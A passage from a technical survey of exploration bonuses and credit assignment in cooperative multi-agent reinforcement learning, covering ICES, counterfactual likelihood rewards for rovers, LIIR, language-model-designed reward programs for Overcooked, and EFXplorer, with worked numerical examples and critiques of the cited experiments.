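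Xinran Li and colleagues write the score as the mutual information between the action and the next latent state. Strictly, mutual information is the average of such divergences over all of an agent's actions, as the formula in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) shows. The score of one action is a single term in that average, which is why it can vary so widely.

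A fixed comparison would prevent the swings. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures a single agent's influence as if it chose all actions equally often, so that the measure doesn't depend on the policy that produced the data. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for influence between agents. With five equally likely actions, lifting while B lifts would always earn $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and each of the other four actions would earn $\ln(5/4) \approx 0.22$. ICES could calculate this without a second encoder by averaging its full prediction over agent $i$'s actions, but it would then have to approximate the divergence.

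### Which effects are worth paying for

An agent can have a large effect without being useful, for instance by kicking the ball out of play in a football match or pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the crate example, a push that moved the crate by 20 instead of 2 would score 2.3 instead of 0.35, whether or not the task had anything to do with crates.

An agent also affects the global state just by moving. If each of five equally common actions leads to a different, certain outcome, each scores $\ln 5$ when predictions are exact. Walking down an empty corridor would then earn as much as opening a door. A compact code may leave out some of these trivial movements, but the training includes no signal about which changes matter for the task.

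Redundant help causes the opposite error. If two robots hold a door open when either could do it alone, removing one robot's action leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither gets any reward for the open door. A kitchen task discussed later shows that individual credit can also fail in practice.

Xinran Li and colleagues illustrate the scores with frames from the counterattack. When one player has the ball, a short pass to a teammate nearer the goal is among the highest-scoring actions, and just before the goal, shooting and sprinting score high. These choices are sensible, but the frames come from a successful attack by fully trained agents, whereas exploration matters most before a team can attack successfully.

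The score also measures effects only one step ahead, which the ICES paper acknowledges as a limitation. If pressing the switch opened the door upstairs three steps later and changed nothing else immediately, the press would earn nothing.

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that influence also has to be focused and sustained. In their test task, two agents must push one of two boxes to a wall. A box barely moves unless both agents push it, and the team gets a reward of 100 when a box reaches the wall. For each agent, their method measures how much more each part of the state changes than it would if that agent acted at random. It gives more weight to parts that vary little, such as the boxes' positions, and a larger reward for influence on a part the team has already been affecting.

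If the team exerts an influence of 1 on the same box for five steps, with equal weights and a discount factor of 0.99, its bonuses add up to about 10.9. If it alternates between the boxes, they add up to about 6.0. ICES gives no such extra reward for persistence.

Only the full method solved the task. It failed without the extra reward for sustained influence because the agents didn't keep to one box, and without the weights because influence spread over everything, including the agents' own positions. Park and colleagues didn't compare their method with ICES on the boxes, so the result is indirect evidence against a one-step score. It is also a counterexample to the idea that a shared bonus is the main obstacle, since their bonus is part of the team's shared reward.

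### Tests by other groups

Pan and colleagues included ICES, built on QPLEX, in their comparison with CERMIC. ICES scored higher than QMIX on all 15 tasks and had the best score on 11 of them if the two versions of CERMIC are excluded. But they didn't run QPLEX without ICES, so some of this advantage may come from QPLEX's better factorization method.

A less favorable result comes from a box-pushing task that Sun, Yao and colleagues, in *TMAE* (2026), used to compare exploration methods. After 60,000 training steps, they counted the successful episodes that occurred during exploration and then tested the trained agents:

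| Method | Successful episodes during training | Win rate in tests |
|---|---|---|
| ICES | 233 | 3.2% |
| RND | 201 | 4.8% |
| EMC | 153 | 5.2% |
| CDS | 12 | 0% |
| QMIX | 0 | 0% |

ICES found the most successes, which suggests that its score can direct a team toward useful effects despite the objections above. But EMC's deployed agents learned more from fewer successes, perhaps because EMC keeps a memory of high returns. All the win rates are very low, and training lasted only 60,000 steps, compared with two million or more in the original ICES experiments, so the order could change with longer training.

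Sun and colleagues address the problem of large but useless effects by learning which parts of the state affect the task reward and directing exploration there. They report better results than ICES in football and StarCraft. However, they estimate which parts matter from differences in reward, so the estimate provides no guidance until the team has received at least one reward.

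## Paying each agent for its part in joint exploration: counterfactual likelihood rewards (2026)

An agent can also earn a bonus for what its latest observation adds to everything the team has seen, whether or not its action changed anything. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), by Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, compares the team's current observations with a version in which one agent's observation is unchanged from the previous step. Each agent gets its own bonus, called CCL, but the bonus is meant to take account of what its teammates observe.

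### Rovers that have to meet

The main test task is multi-rover exploration, in which a team of rovers drives around a flat area containing one or more targets (points of interest). A target counts as observed only when a minimum number of rovers, called the coupling factor, are within a certain radius of it at the same time. At the end of the episode, the team receives a reward equal to the value of the observed targets divided by the value of all targets. The higher the coupling factor, the less often rovers that move independently will meet it by chance.

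*Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) had already given each rover a bonus for observations it had rarely made in the current episode. The paper also tried a difference reward, the team's reward minus what it would have been without that rover. When a target needs three rovers, each rover there gets credit for the whole target if there are exactly three, but no credit if there are four. The difference is also zero whenever the team's reward is zero, so it gives no guidance before the first success. CCL instead applies a counterfactual to observations, which are available from the first step.

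A second method, from *Entropy Maximization in High Dimensional Multiagent State Spaces* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2023), replaced the visit count with local entropy. A rover earned $\ln(D+1)$, where $D$ was the distance from its current observation to the fifth-nearest one in the same episode. Individual rovers learned to explore, while an evolutionary algorithm selected whole teams by the task reward. In *Learning Diverse Multiagent Behaviors* (2025), Aydeniz explains that exploring each agent's own observations is far more feasible than exploring the joint space, but proposes covering both in future work.

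### Why joint observations are hard to compare

To tell whether a joint observation is new, a learning system has to measure its distance from earlier observations and estimate how common similar ones are. If an encoder keeps learning, those distances drift, as do the novelty estimates that Böhmer and colleagues described.

In *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) avoided this for single agents by using an encoder with fixed random weights. Their bonus is based on the distance from an encoded observation to its nearest neighbors in the replay buffer. In simulated locomotion tasks, agents with the random encoder learned from less data than agents whose encoders kept learning. On a running task with sparse rewards, the method reached an average return of 601.6, while two standard algorithms failed.

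CCL uses the same idea with weaker justification. Seo and colleagues worked with camera images and argued that the structure of convolutional networks captures visual similarity even with random weights. CCL's encoder is an ordinary three-layer network that takes the rovers' sensor readings as input. The distances between its encodings don't drift, but they may not reflect the differences that matter for the task.

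Fixed weights also don't reduce the size of the joint space. CCL reduces each agent's observation to four numbers, so a team of three has a 12-number code and a team of ten has a 40-number code. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that the bias of a standard nearest-neighbor estimator has an upper bound that shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the total number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many samples in four dimensions, 4,096 times as many in 12, and about a trillion times as many in 40. The actual bias may shrink faster, but the proof assumes independent samples, and consecutive steps of an episode are not independent.

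CCL's memory is episodic, which keeps out observations from outdated policies but leaves very few samples, since a rover episode lasts only 50 steps. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer acknowledge that the loss of accuracy in larger teams may make CCL less effective. Li and Zhu (2025) are more optimistic about estimators that avoid modeling the density. In *Self-Supervised Multi-Agent Diversity with Nonparametric Entropy Maximization*, they say that theirs scales well in high-dimensional multi-agent environments.

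### Calculating the bonus

For agent $i$, the calculation at each step is as follows.

1. The fixed encoder turns every agent's observation into a short code.
2. A counterfactual copy replaces agent $i$'s code with its code from the previous step and leaves the teammates' codes unchanged.
3. A nearest-neighbor search in the memory sets a radius, which applies to both versions.
4. The algorithm counts the neighbors within that radius, $n$ for the actual version and $n'$ for the counterfactual one.
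5. It takes the difference $d_i = \psi(n+1) - \psi(n'+1)$.

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm but corrects for small counts. For whole numbers, the difference is a sum of fractions. If $n = 2$ and $n' = 8$, it is $-(1/3 + 1/4 + \dots + 1/8) \approx -1.22$. Swapping the counts gives 1.22.

The last step uses the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which turns any number into a positive one. CCL averages the result over nearest-neighbor searches with $k = 3$, 5 and 7 to make it less sensitive to the size of the neighborhood.

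CCL's counterfactual concerns an agent's observation, whereas the one in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* leaves out the agent's action. An observation can change because of something a teammate did. When one robot presses the switch that opens a door upstairs, CCL's comparison therefore credits the robot that sees the door open, not the one that pressed the switch. Similarly, a parked rover's sensor readings change when a teammate drives past.

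### A minus sign that reverses the meaning

The paper's definition and its algorithm are inconsistent. Under the definition, observations that are more likely given what the teammates observe get a higher bonus, so the bonus should increase with $d_i$. The algorithm changes the sign of $d_i$ before applying softplus, which makes the bonus decrease instead.

| Neighbors, actual | Neighbors, counterfactual | Bonus without the sign change | Bonus in the algorithm |
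|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.26 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.26 |

Suppose a rover has spent most of an episode beside its teammates and now drives off alone. Its new observation has few neighbors in memory and its previous one has many, as in the first row. The algorithm rewards the rover for leaving, while the definition would reward it for going back.

*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) introduced the counting method and also used minus signs, but for a different reason. Its method sets a radius using both variables together, then counts neighbors within that radius in each variable's own space. Each count estimates how common a value is by itself. A higher count lowers the estimated mutual information because, for a given number of joint neighbors, a value that is common anyway gives less information about the other variable.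 If CCL's counts cover only agent $i$'s codes, they estimate how common its observation is overall, not how likely it is given the teammates. Counts over the whole team's code would compare the two conditional likelihoods, but the algorithm would then reward the less likely observation.

In both cases, the algorithm effectively gives an agent a novelty bonus when its latest observation is rarer than its previous one. This fits the paper's explanation that CCL reduces redundant exploration by rewarding unique contributions, but the definition doesn't, since it could give an agent a high bonus for staying in a familiar formation. However, a familiar formation could also help rovers that all have to reach the same target, so good results in the rover task can't show which sign the experiments used.

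Under either sign, the softplus rewards a rover more for going back and forth between a common observation and a rare one than for keeping the same observation. Ignoring changes to the memory in between, a rover that moves from the common observation to the rare one and back receives $1.48 + 0.26 = 1.74$ over two steps, while a rover whose observation stays the same receives $2 \times 0.69 = 1.39$. Without the softplus, the rewards for the two moves would cancel out. The extra reward shrinks as the rare observation becomes common, but an episodic memory makes it available again in the next episode.

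In large teams, CCL may also stop distinguishing between observations. Kraskov and colleagues warn that in very high dimensions the shared radius tends to be much larger than typical distances within one variable's own space. Nearly every remembered observation then counts as a neighbor. The algorithm's bonus is 0.74 with counts of 40 and 44, and 0.65 with the counts reversed, so the agent has little reason to prefer either observation.

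### One target or two

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer trained the rovers with MAPPO and averaged the results over ten runs. They used these teams:

| Targets | Team sizes | Coupling factors |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 6, 8 and 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| One | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 |

With two targets, rovers trained on local entropy did moderately well, but rovers trained with CCL did better at every coupling factor. With one target, the local-entropy rovers failed to observe it, but the CCL rovers learned to. Maps of their movements show the local-entropy rovers crowding into the same regions and the CCL rovers covering more of the area.

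The paper attributes CCL's success to this reduction in redundancy. Spreading out plausibly helps the rovers find the target, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the one-target tasks, the coupling factor equals the team size, so all the rovers must be at the target at the same time to earn the reward.

Another part of the reward may explain the gathering. The rovers learn from

$$r^i = r^{team} + V(s)\,r^i_{CCL},$$

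where $V(s)$ is the value of the target. This multiplier takes effect only when a rover enters the target's radius. Aydeniz and colleagues had introduced the same device for their novelty bonus in 2023, and the local-entropy paper calls such multipliers task-specific. A single rover at the target therefore gets a signal that it has found something valuable, even if its teammates are far away and the team's reward is still zero.

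Suppose the multiplier is 5 at a target and 1 elsewhere. A rover parked beside the target, with nothing moving around it, has the same observation as one step earlier, so its two counts are equal. It receives a reward of $5 \times 0.69 \approx 3.5$ per step, more than the 1.48 for a rare observation elsewhere. The team's reward for the whole episode is at most 1. CCL can thus reward a rover for waiting at the target until the others arrive, as the task requires.

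Local entropy gives rovers no such incentive to wait. Once a parked rover has made the same observation often enough, the distance from that observation to its nearest neighbors is zero, and so is the rover's bonus, whatever the multiplier. This could explain much of the difference between the two methods with one target, even if the counterfactual contributes nothing. Subtracting 0.69 from CCL's bonus would remove the reward for waiting. A run with that change, or one without the multiplier, would show how much that reward matters.

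Whether local entropy fails also depends on the setting. In the study by Aydeniz and colleagues, rovers with a local-entropy bonus learned to coordinate in tasks where visit counts failed. One setup had eight rovers, a coupling factor of 5 and nine densely placed targets, and the evolutionary algorithm could keep a team that happened to succeed. The rovers trained with MAPPO on a single distant target had neither the dense targets nor a way to keep successful teams.

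### Combining the two bonuses

CCL and local entropy can also work together. The combined reward is

$$r^i = r^{team} + V(s)\,\big(r^i_{CCL} + \alpha\, r^i_{local}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of local entropy. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The best was 0.5 in settings where local entropy already did moderately well by itself, and 0.1 where it failed. A designer may therefore need to know how well local entropy works on a task before choosing its weight.

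The combination often learned faster at first than CCL alone, and in some settings it reached a higher peak. Its advantage was smaller with one target, where the rovers depend more on coordination and extra variety in each rover's own observations does less to bring them together.

The experiments mainly compare the method with local entropy, so they don't separate the effect of using the whole team's observations from the effect of the counterfactual. A comparison with a shared bonus for new joint observations, computed with the same encoder and multiplier, would have tested whether working out each rover's contribution improves results.

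### Three games without the multiplier

Three further tests avoid the multiplier problem because the agents receive only the team's reward and the intrinsic reward. In each game, three cooperating agents face one adversary that is also learning. In Physical Deception, they try to reach a landmark while keeping the adversary away from it. In Keep Away, the adversary tries to push them off their target, and in Predator–Prey, they have to catch a faster adversary. CCL beat local entropy in all three games, and adding local entropy to CCL brought further gains that varied by game.

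These results are better evidence for CCL itself, but the games are difficult in a different way from the rover task. In Physical Deception and Keep Away, the reward depends on the agents' distances from a landmark. It arrives only at the end of an episode, but it can indicate whether the team got closer even when the episode was unsuccessful. The rovers, by contrast, usually receive zero until enough of them meet. Each of the three games also has only three cooperating agents, too few to test the expected loss of accuracy in larger teams.

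## Judging bonuses by the team's result: learned individual rewards and a kitchen where individual credit fails

Every bonus so far rests on a designer's guess about what is worth rewarding, such as novelty, coverage or influence. Researchers can test that guess against the team's task return, which Iqbal and Sha used to choose among five ready-made rules. Researchers can also use the return to shape the reward function itself, either by making small adjustments during training or by choosing between complete reward programs.

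### A reward that learns from the team's return

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, gave each agent its own learned reward. A network with parameters $\eta_i$ turns agent $i$'s observation and action into a number, $r_i^{in}$. The agent's policy, with parameters $\theta_i$, learns from what they call a proxy reward:

$$r_i^{proxy} = r^{ex} + \lambda\, r_i^{in}$$

Training has two levels. At the lower level, each policy takes a step toward a higher proxy return. At the upper level, each reward network changes in whatever direction would have made that step better for the team, as measured by the task reward alone:

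$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i^{proxy}, \qquad \eta_i' = \eta_i + \beta\;\nabla_{\theta_i'} J^{ex}\;\nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_i'$$

Here $J_i^{proxy}$ and $J^{ex}$ are the expected proxy and task returns, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second formula uses the chain rule to multiply the effect of the new policy on the task return by the effect of the learned reward on the new policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) developed this method for single agents in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*.

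Suppose two robots each press a switch or wait, with equal probability. The team earns 1 if robot 1 presses, whatever robot 2 does. Robot $i$'s learned reward is a single number, $\eta_i$, which it receives for pressing. Both numbers start at zero, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are all 1.

1. A robot's probability of pressing is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, so both $\theta$ start at zero. The gradient of its proxy return is $p_i(1-p_i)$ times what pressing adds to its proxy reward. That is 0.25 × 1 for robot 1 and 0.25 × 0 for robot 2.
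2. Robot 1's parameter therefore rises to 0.25, and its probability of pressing rises from 50% to 56%. Robot 2's policy stays the same.
3. For robot 1, the first factor of the upper level is 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.246 and the second is 0.25. Their product is about 0.06, so $\eta_1$ becomes 0.06.
4. For robot 2, the first factor is zero, because its pressing does nothing for the team. $\eta_2$ stays at zero.

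Next time, robot 1 has a slightly stronger incentive to press than the task reward alone would give it, and robot 2 still has none.

These are averages over many episodes. In a single episode where both robots press and the team earns 1, both robots get the same sampled gradient, so both learned rewards rise. Only a comparison with episodes where robot 1 waits can separate them. LIIR makes that comparison with a central critic trained on the task reward.

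### Credit assignment, with nothing to explore by

LIIR's reward is intrinsic in that the learning system computes it, but it doesn't depend on novelty. It favors actions that have already coincided with better results for the team. LIIR is therefore a method of credit assignment, closer in purpose to COMA than to a curiosity bonus. Du and colleagues discuss the two methods together in their later review of cooperation.

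The first factor of the upper level, $\nabla_{\theta_i'} J^{ex}$, is the ordinary policy gradient that an agent trained only on the task reward would follow. The learned reward therefore adds no new information about the task, but it can accumulate evidence from many updates and apply it to similar situations, which may help when each batch of experience is noisy. According to the review, the proxy return also preserves the original goal, since the learned reward exists to raise the task return. I read this as an aim rather than a guarantee, because the upper level accounts for the effect of only one policy update.

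Until the team earns its first task reward, every return is zero, so the first factor is zero and the reward networks don't change. Their random starting weights still output small arbitrary rewards, which shape the policies. If $\eta_2$ had started at 0.3 in the example and the team had earned nothing, robot 2 would have drifted toward pressing even though pressing had earned the team nothing, and the method wouldn't have corrected this until the returns began to vary.

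### What the StarCraft battles showed

Du and colleagues tested LIIR on four StarCraft II maps, two with identical marines on each side and two with mixed units. According to the published reviews from NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, LIIR showed clear benefits in a comparison that included independent learners, a central critic, COMA and QMIX. The reviewers doubted the method's novelty, since they saw it as a fairly direct extension of the single-agent method, and they questioned the use of a single domain. One also noticed that the agents' learned rewards often overlapped, although the method was meant to make agents behave differently. Du and colleagues replied that most agents might have similar observations and so receive similar rewards.

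The reply also offers evidence that the learned rewards are sensible. Among units with less than half their health, those with lower health tended to get a lower reward for attacking. The cosine similarity between health and reward was 0.55 on one map and 0.67 on another. This evidence is weaker than it looks because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. If health were spread evenly between 0 and 50% and the reward for attacking were a positive constant, the similarity would be 0.87 even though the two were unrelated. A correlation coefficient would have avoided this problem.

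Du and colleagues then added a small game in which two agents move along a number line toward a target, and found that LIIR gave reasonable rewards to moves both toward and away from the target. But the team's reward in this game changes whenever either agent gets closer, so it is informative from the first step. StarCraft's standard rewards for damage are also frequent, so neither test shows what LIIR does when rewards are rare.

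LIIR did less well when Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) retested it in *AIIR-MIX*, with five runs on each of four maps. It performed well with eight marines on each side, but it learned slowly and performed poorly on the three maps with mixed units. One of these was 3s5z, with three ranged and five melee units per side, which Du and colleagues had named as the map where LIIR could do much better than its rivals. Li, Liu and colleagues had less reason to get the best performance from LIIR because they had designed a competing method. That method replaces the weighted sum in the proxy reward with a small network that mixes the two rewards, and it beat LIIR on all four maps.

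A system needs some other source of information to learn anything before its first success. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an RND novelty bonus alongside the learned reward, while *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds human expertise. A language model given the rules of the task can supply some of that expertise.

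### Reward programs written by a language model

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol to write reward programs for teams of two agents. Each program has up to 12 terms and gives each agent bonuses for events such as putting an ingredient in a pot. An agent learns from its half of the task reward plus its own bonuses.

The search starts from an existing reward and proceeds as follows.

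1. A diagnostic module, fixed before the search, examines the current program. In the cooking tasks, it replays a recorded moment twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and reports which the program pays more.
2. The language model reads these measurements and the training records, revises the program, and can try out a revision in short training runs.
3. Each finished candidate gets a full training run of 409,600 steps. The program with the highest task return becomes the starting point for the second round. Each round has two candidates.
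4. The winner trains again with a second random seed. It replaces the initial reward only if its average task return over both seeds is higher.

The language model can therefore propose any reward, but the search keeps or discards it based only on the team's task return. LIIR applies the same test after every policy update, whereas the search applies it after a whole training run.

Two of the tasks come from Overcooked. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the chefs. The supplier has the ingredients and dishes and must pass them to the cook. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, but a chef can start cooking with fewer. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef has a complete kitchen, and they share two pots. The third task is a foraging game in which both agents must stand by a piece of food to collect it.

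Urgun and Gungor compared five rewards. The manual one pays 5 when a chef collects a cooked soup, and 3 when a chef adds an ingredient to a pot or fetches a dish at a useful moment. It splits each payment equally between the chefs. (In foraging, it pays for getting closer to the nearest food.) A search modeled on Eureka, an earlier method, shows the language model training records but gives it no tools. The last two searches use a tool-using agent, with and without the diagnostic module. These are the average returns over five new seeds:

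| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Manual | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Agent without module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

In both kitchens, the chefs learned nothing from the task reward alone, so LIIR would have no gradient to follow there. The rewards from the full method did best everywhere, but several of the leads are small or uncertain, and each search ran only once. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for the advantage over the manual reward runs from −8.8 to 50.3. After twice as much training, the Eureka-style reward scored nearly as high as the full method's (163.1 against 168.0), and the intervals for all three comparisons included zero.

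Selecting by return can pick a program that scored well only by luck. In Forced Coordination, the winning program scored 128.7 in its development run but averaged 87.2 on new seeds. In foraging, the best candidates from the Eureka-style search and from the agent without the module both failed the check on the second seed, but the table still includes them.

### Soups that nobody ordered

For Forced Coordination, the agents' searches began with Overcooked's built-in reward, which gives the same bonuses as the manual reward but only to the chef that performs the action. Teams trained on it learned to collect the 5 points for picking up a soup without making the soup the task required. In 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

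The language model's first fix penalized starting and picking up invalid soups. The agents stopped making invalid soups, but they also stopped doing everything else, and the return was zero. The next candidate added a shared reward for useful ingredient placements and a small penalty for holding a dish too early, and the return rose to 110.7. The winning version also rewarded the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup.

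In the foraging task, the manual reward also drew teammates apart by rewarding each agent's own progress. It gave an agent an average bonus of 0.056 for approaching its own nearest food, even when this took the pair farther from any food they could reach together. The selected reward replaced that bonus with a small penalty and nearly tripled the bonus for progress toward a common target.

### Moving the credit without changing the total

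The jump to 110.7 came from several changes at once, so Urgun and Gungor tested the allocation of credit separately. When the cook places a useful ingredient in the pot, the selected reward gives 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. The control version gives all 6 to the cook. The other terms and the team's total for every event stay the same, which Urgun and Gungor confirmed by replaying all 120,000 steps of the final test episodes.

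They made a second comparison between the manual reward, which splits every payment, and the built-in one, which pays only the acting chef. The results were as follows:

| Reward | Credit shared | Credit to the acting chef only |
|---|---|---|
| Manual payments | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Selected reward | about 68.1 | 0.4 |

A return of 0.4 is one valid soup in 50 episodes. The return fell in every seed, and the 95% intervals for the two drops (40.9 to 91.6 and 52.5 to 83.6) are far from zero. The selected reward gave the cook a third more for each placement, but useful placements fell by 85%, from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The cook makes these placements with ingredients that only the supplier can pass.

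Urgun and Gungor explain that the supplier stops supplying ingredients once it has no share of the credit. Strictly speaking, the suppliers in the control teams never learned to supply reliably, because those teams trained from scratch. They still received half of the reward of 20 for each delivered soup, and another reward when the cook collected a valid soup, but these came only at the end of a long chain of actions. Suppose that, early in training, one passed onion in five ends up in the pot. With shared credit, the supplier is rewarded for each onion that does. Without it, three onions in a row have to reach the pot, which happens 0.8% of the time, and then the chefs still have to cook the soup, pass a dish and collect the soup before the supplier gets any reward.

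The comparison between the manual and built-in rewards shows this mechanism less clearly. Each of the 407 invalid soups needed at least one onion and a dish from the supplier's side, so those suppliers helped, but not enough to make a valid soup. With the built-in reward, the cook also still received the full 5 points for a one-onion soup and had little reason to wait for two more onions. The selected reward penalizes such soups, so its control version better isolates the effect of the supplier's missing credit.

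The review by Du and colleagues describes a similar problem in football. If players receive a personal payment for each goal, a teammate in a good position to pass may prefer to shoot. In the kitchen, the supplier can't make the final touch, so a reward for that touch leaves the supplier with almost nothing to gain.

### What this means for novelty bonuses

The kitchen test doesn't show that individual novelty bonuses would fail in the same way, because it used task-shaping rewards. Someone who knew the recipe chose which events earn these rewards, and the rewards don't shrink with repetition. A novelty bonus does shrink, and it doesn't depend on finishing any particular step. A supplier with its own novelty bonus could be rewarded for passing an onion to a part of the counter it had never used, whatever the cook did next.

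ICES found the opposite for an exploration bonus, where individual scores worked better than one collective score. The two results are compatible because the methods reward different things. ICES scores each agent's own effect on the global state, so a supplier would get credit as soon as it passed an onion across the counter. The kitchen's control version rewards whoever performs the last step, which measures contribution poorly when that step needs two chefs. A difference reward would credit both chefs for the placement, since neither could have done it alone. Urgun and Gungor didn't test a difference reward, so their experiment is evidence against rewarding only the acting agent, not against individual credit in general.

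In the Overcooked kitchens of Jiang and colleagues, agents rewarded with the shared sum of their novelty scores did better than agents each rewarded for their own novelty and for influencing their teammate. This is the closest evidence on novelty, and it agrees with the credit test, although it compares different bonuses rather than different ways of dividing the same one.

The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor used a version of MAPPO that keeps each agent's reward separate. A learner that sums all the individual rewards into one team reward would receive the same signal from both versions of the selected reward. EMC averages its agents' curiosity before dividing credit among them, so moving curiosity from one agent to another would make no difference.

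## Letting the bonus act only when the task does not suffer: EFXplorer (2026)

A search over reward programs can detect a harmful bonus only after a whole training run. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, by Son, Jung and colleagues, presents EFXplorer, a method that makes a similar check at every step of an episode. EFXplorer gives each agent an individual bonus for exploring, but is meant to ignore that bonus wherever it would reduce the team's task reward.

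### What a weighted sum does to a team

Adding β times a bonus to the task reward biases the policy for as long as the bonus lasts, as Whitney and colleagues argued. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a single agent on a small map. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top. A corridor at the bottom contained objects that moved to new random places at the start of each episode, so the RND bonus there never ran out. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

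In a team, the damage also affects agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose robots A and B are carrying the fallen beam, and A lets go with one hand to try an unfamiliar movement. The beam tips, the team loses 1, and A receives an individual bonus of 1.5. With β = 1, A's reward for the step is 0.5 and B's is −1. Training then makes A's disruptive movement more likely and B's steady grip less likely, as if B's own behavior had caused the loss. Son and colleagues argue that teammates respond by falling back on individually stable behavior, and coordination collapses.

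### The single-agent predecessor

Chen and colleagues' remedy was Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It maximizes the same sum, but on the condition that the resulting policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy would. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The exploring policy learns from

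$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{ext} + r^{int},$$

where α is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce a condition. It falls when the exploring policy earns more task reward than the standard and rises when it earns less.

On 61 Atari games, an agent with the plain RND bonus had a 49% chance of beating one trained only on the task reward. With EIPO, the chance was 65%. EIPO also kept the benefit in the games where RND helps. Its average normalized score there was 436, compared with 427 for the better version of plain RND, although both averages are very uncertain. An adaptation of the separate policies of Schäfer and colleagues averaged 1.5 in those games. EIPO's gains were less consistent with the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues, so its settings may depend on the bonus.

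The choice of standard also matters. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) use a policy trained only on the helper reward as the standard, and they criticize EIPO's rule for alternating between its two policies as complex and hard to tune. When task rewards are rare, a policy trained on the task reward alone may earn nothing, so almost any behavior would meet the standard it sets.

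### Exploration as the goal, the task as a floor

EFXplorer compares the team with its own recent past. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i J_{i,int}(\pi^i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{ext}(\pi) \ge J_{ext}(\hat\pi),$$

where $J_{i,int}$ is agent $i$'s expected total bonus, $J_{ext}$ is the team's expected task return, and $\hat\pi$ is a reference policy, such as the team's policy before the current update. The task return no longer appears in the quantity to maximize. It only has to stay at least where it was.

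To solve this, Son and colleagues use the epigraph form, a standard way to rewrite a constrained problem. It adds one number $z_i$ per agent, called the exploration budget, and looks for the largest budgets at which some policy can keep this minimum from going below zero:

$$\min\big\{\,J_{ext}(\pi) - J_{ext}(\hat\pi),\ \ J_{i,int}(\pi^i) - z_i\,\big\}$$

The word "budget" is misleading, because $z_i$ is an amount of exploration to reach, not a limit on it. An invented choice between three policies for one agent shows how the rule works:

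| Policy | Change in task return | Exploration | Sum, β = 0.5 | Sum, β = 1 | Minimum, z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −2 |
| Balanced | +1 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Reckless | −2 | 9 | 2.5 | 7 | −2 |

At any budget above 5, all three minimums are negative, so 5 is the largest workable budget and the balanced policy is selected. A weighted sum selects the reckless policy whenever β is above 0.75, and a designer would have to know that threshold in advance.

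Robotics researchers had already used the epigraph form for safety. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues use it to train teams of robots that must never violate a safety constraint, a setting in which other algorithms train unstably. Son and colleagues adapted a safety method of this kind to their problem, but it learned nothing in a task where four agents push a heavy package. They explain that the method treats every temporary loss of task advantage as a serious violation, although exploration often requires such losses.

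### One step, three rules

Episode totals give little information about single actions, so EFXplorer computes two numbers at each step. The task advantage is how much better the team's joint action is than what the reference policy achieves on average from the same state. The exploration surplus is the bonus the agent still expects to collect, minus its remaining budget. After a step with bonus $r^{int}_t$, the budget $z_t$ becomes $(z_t - r^{int}_t)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For example, with a budget of 3, a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the new budget is about 2.53.

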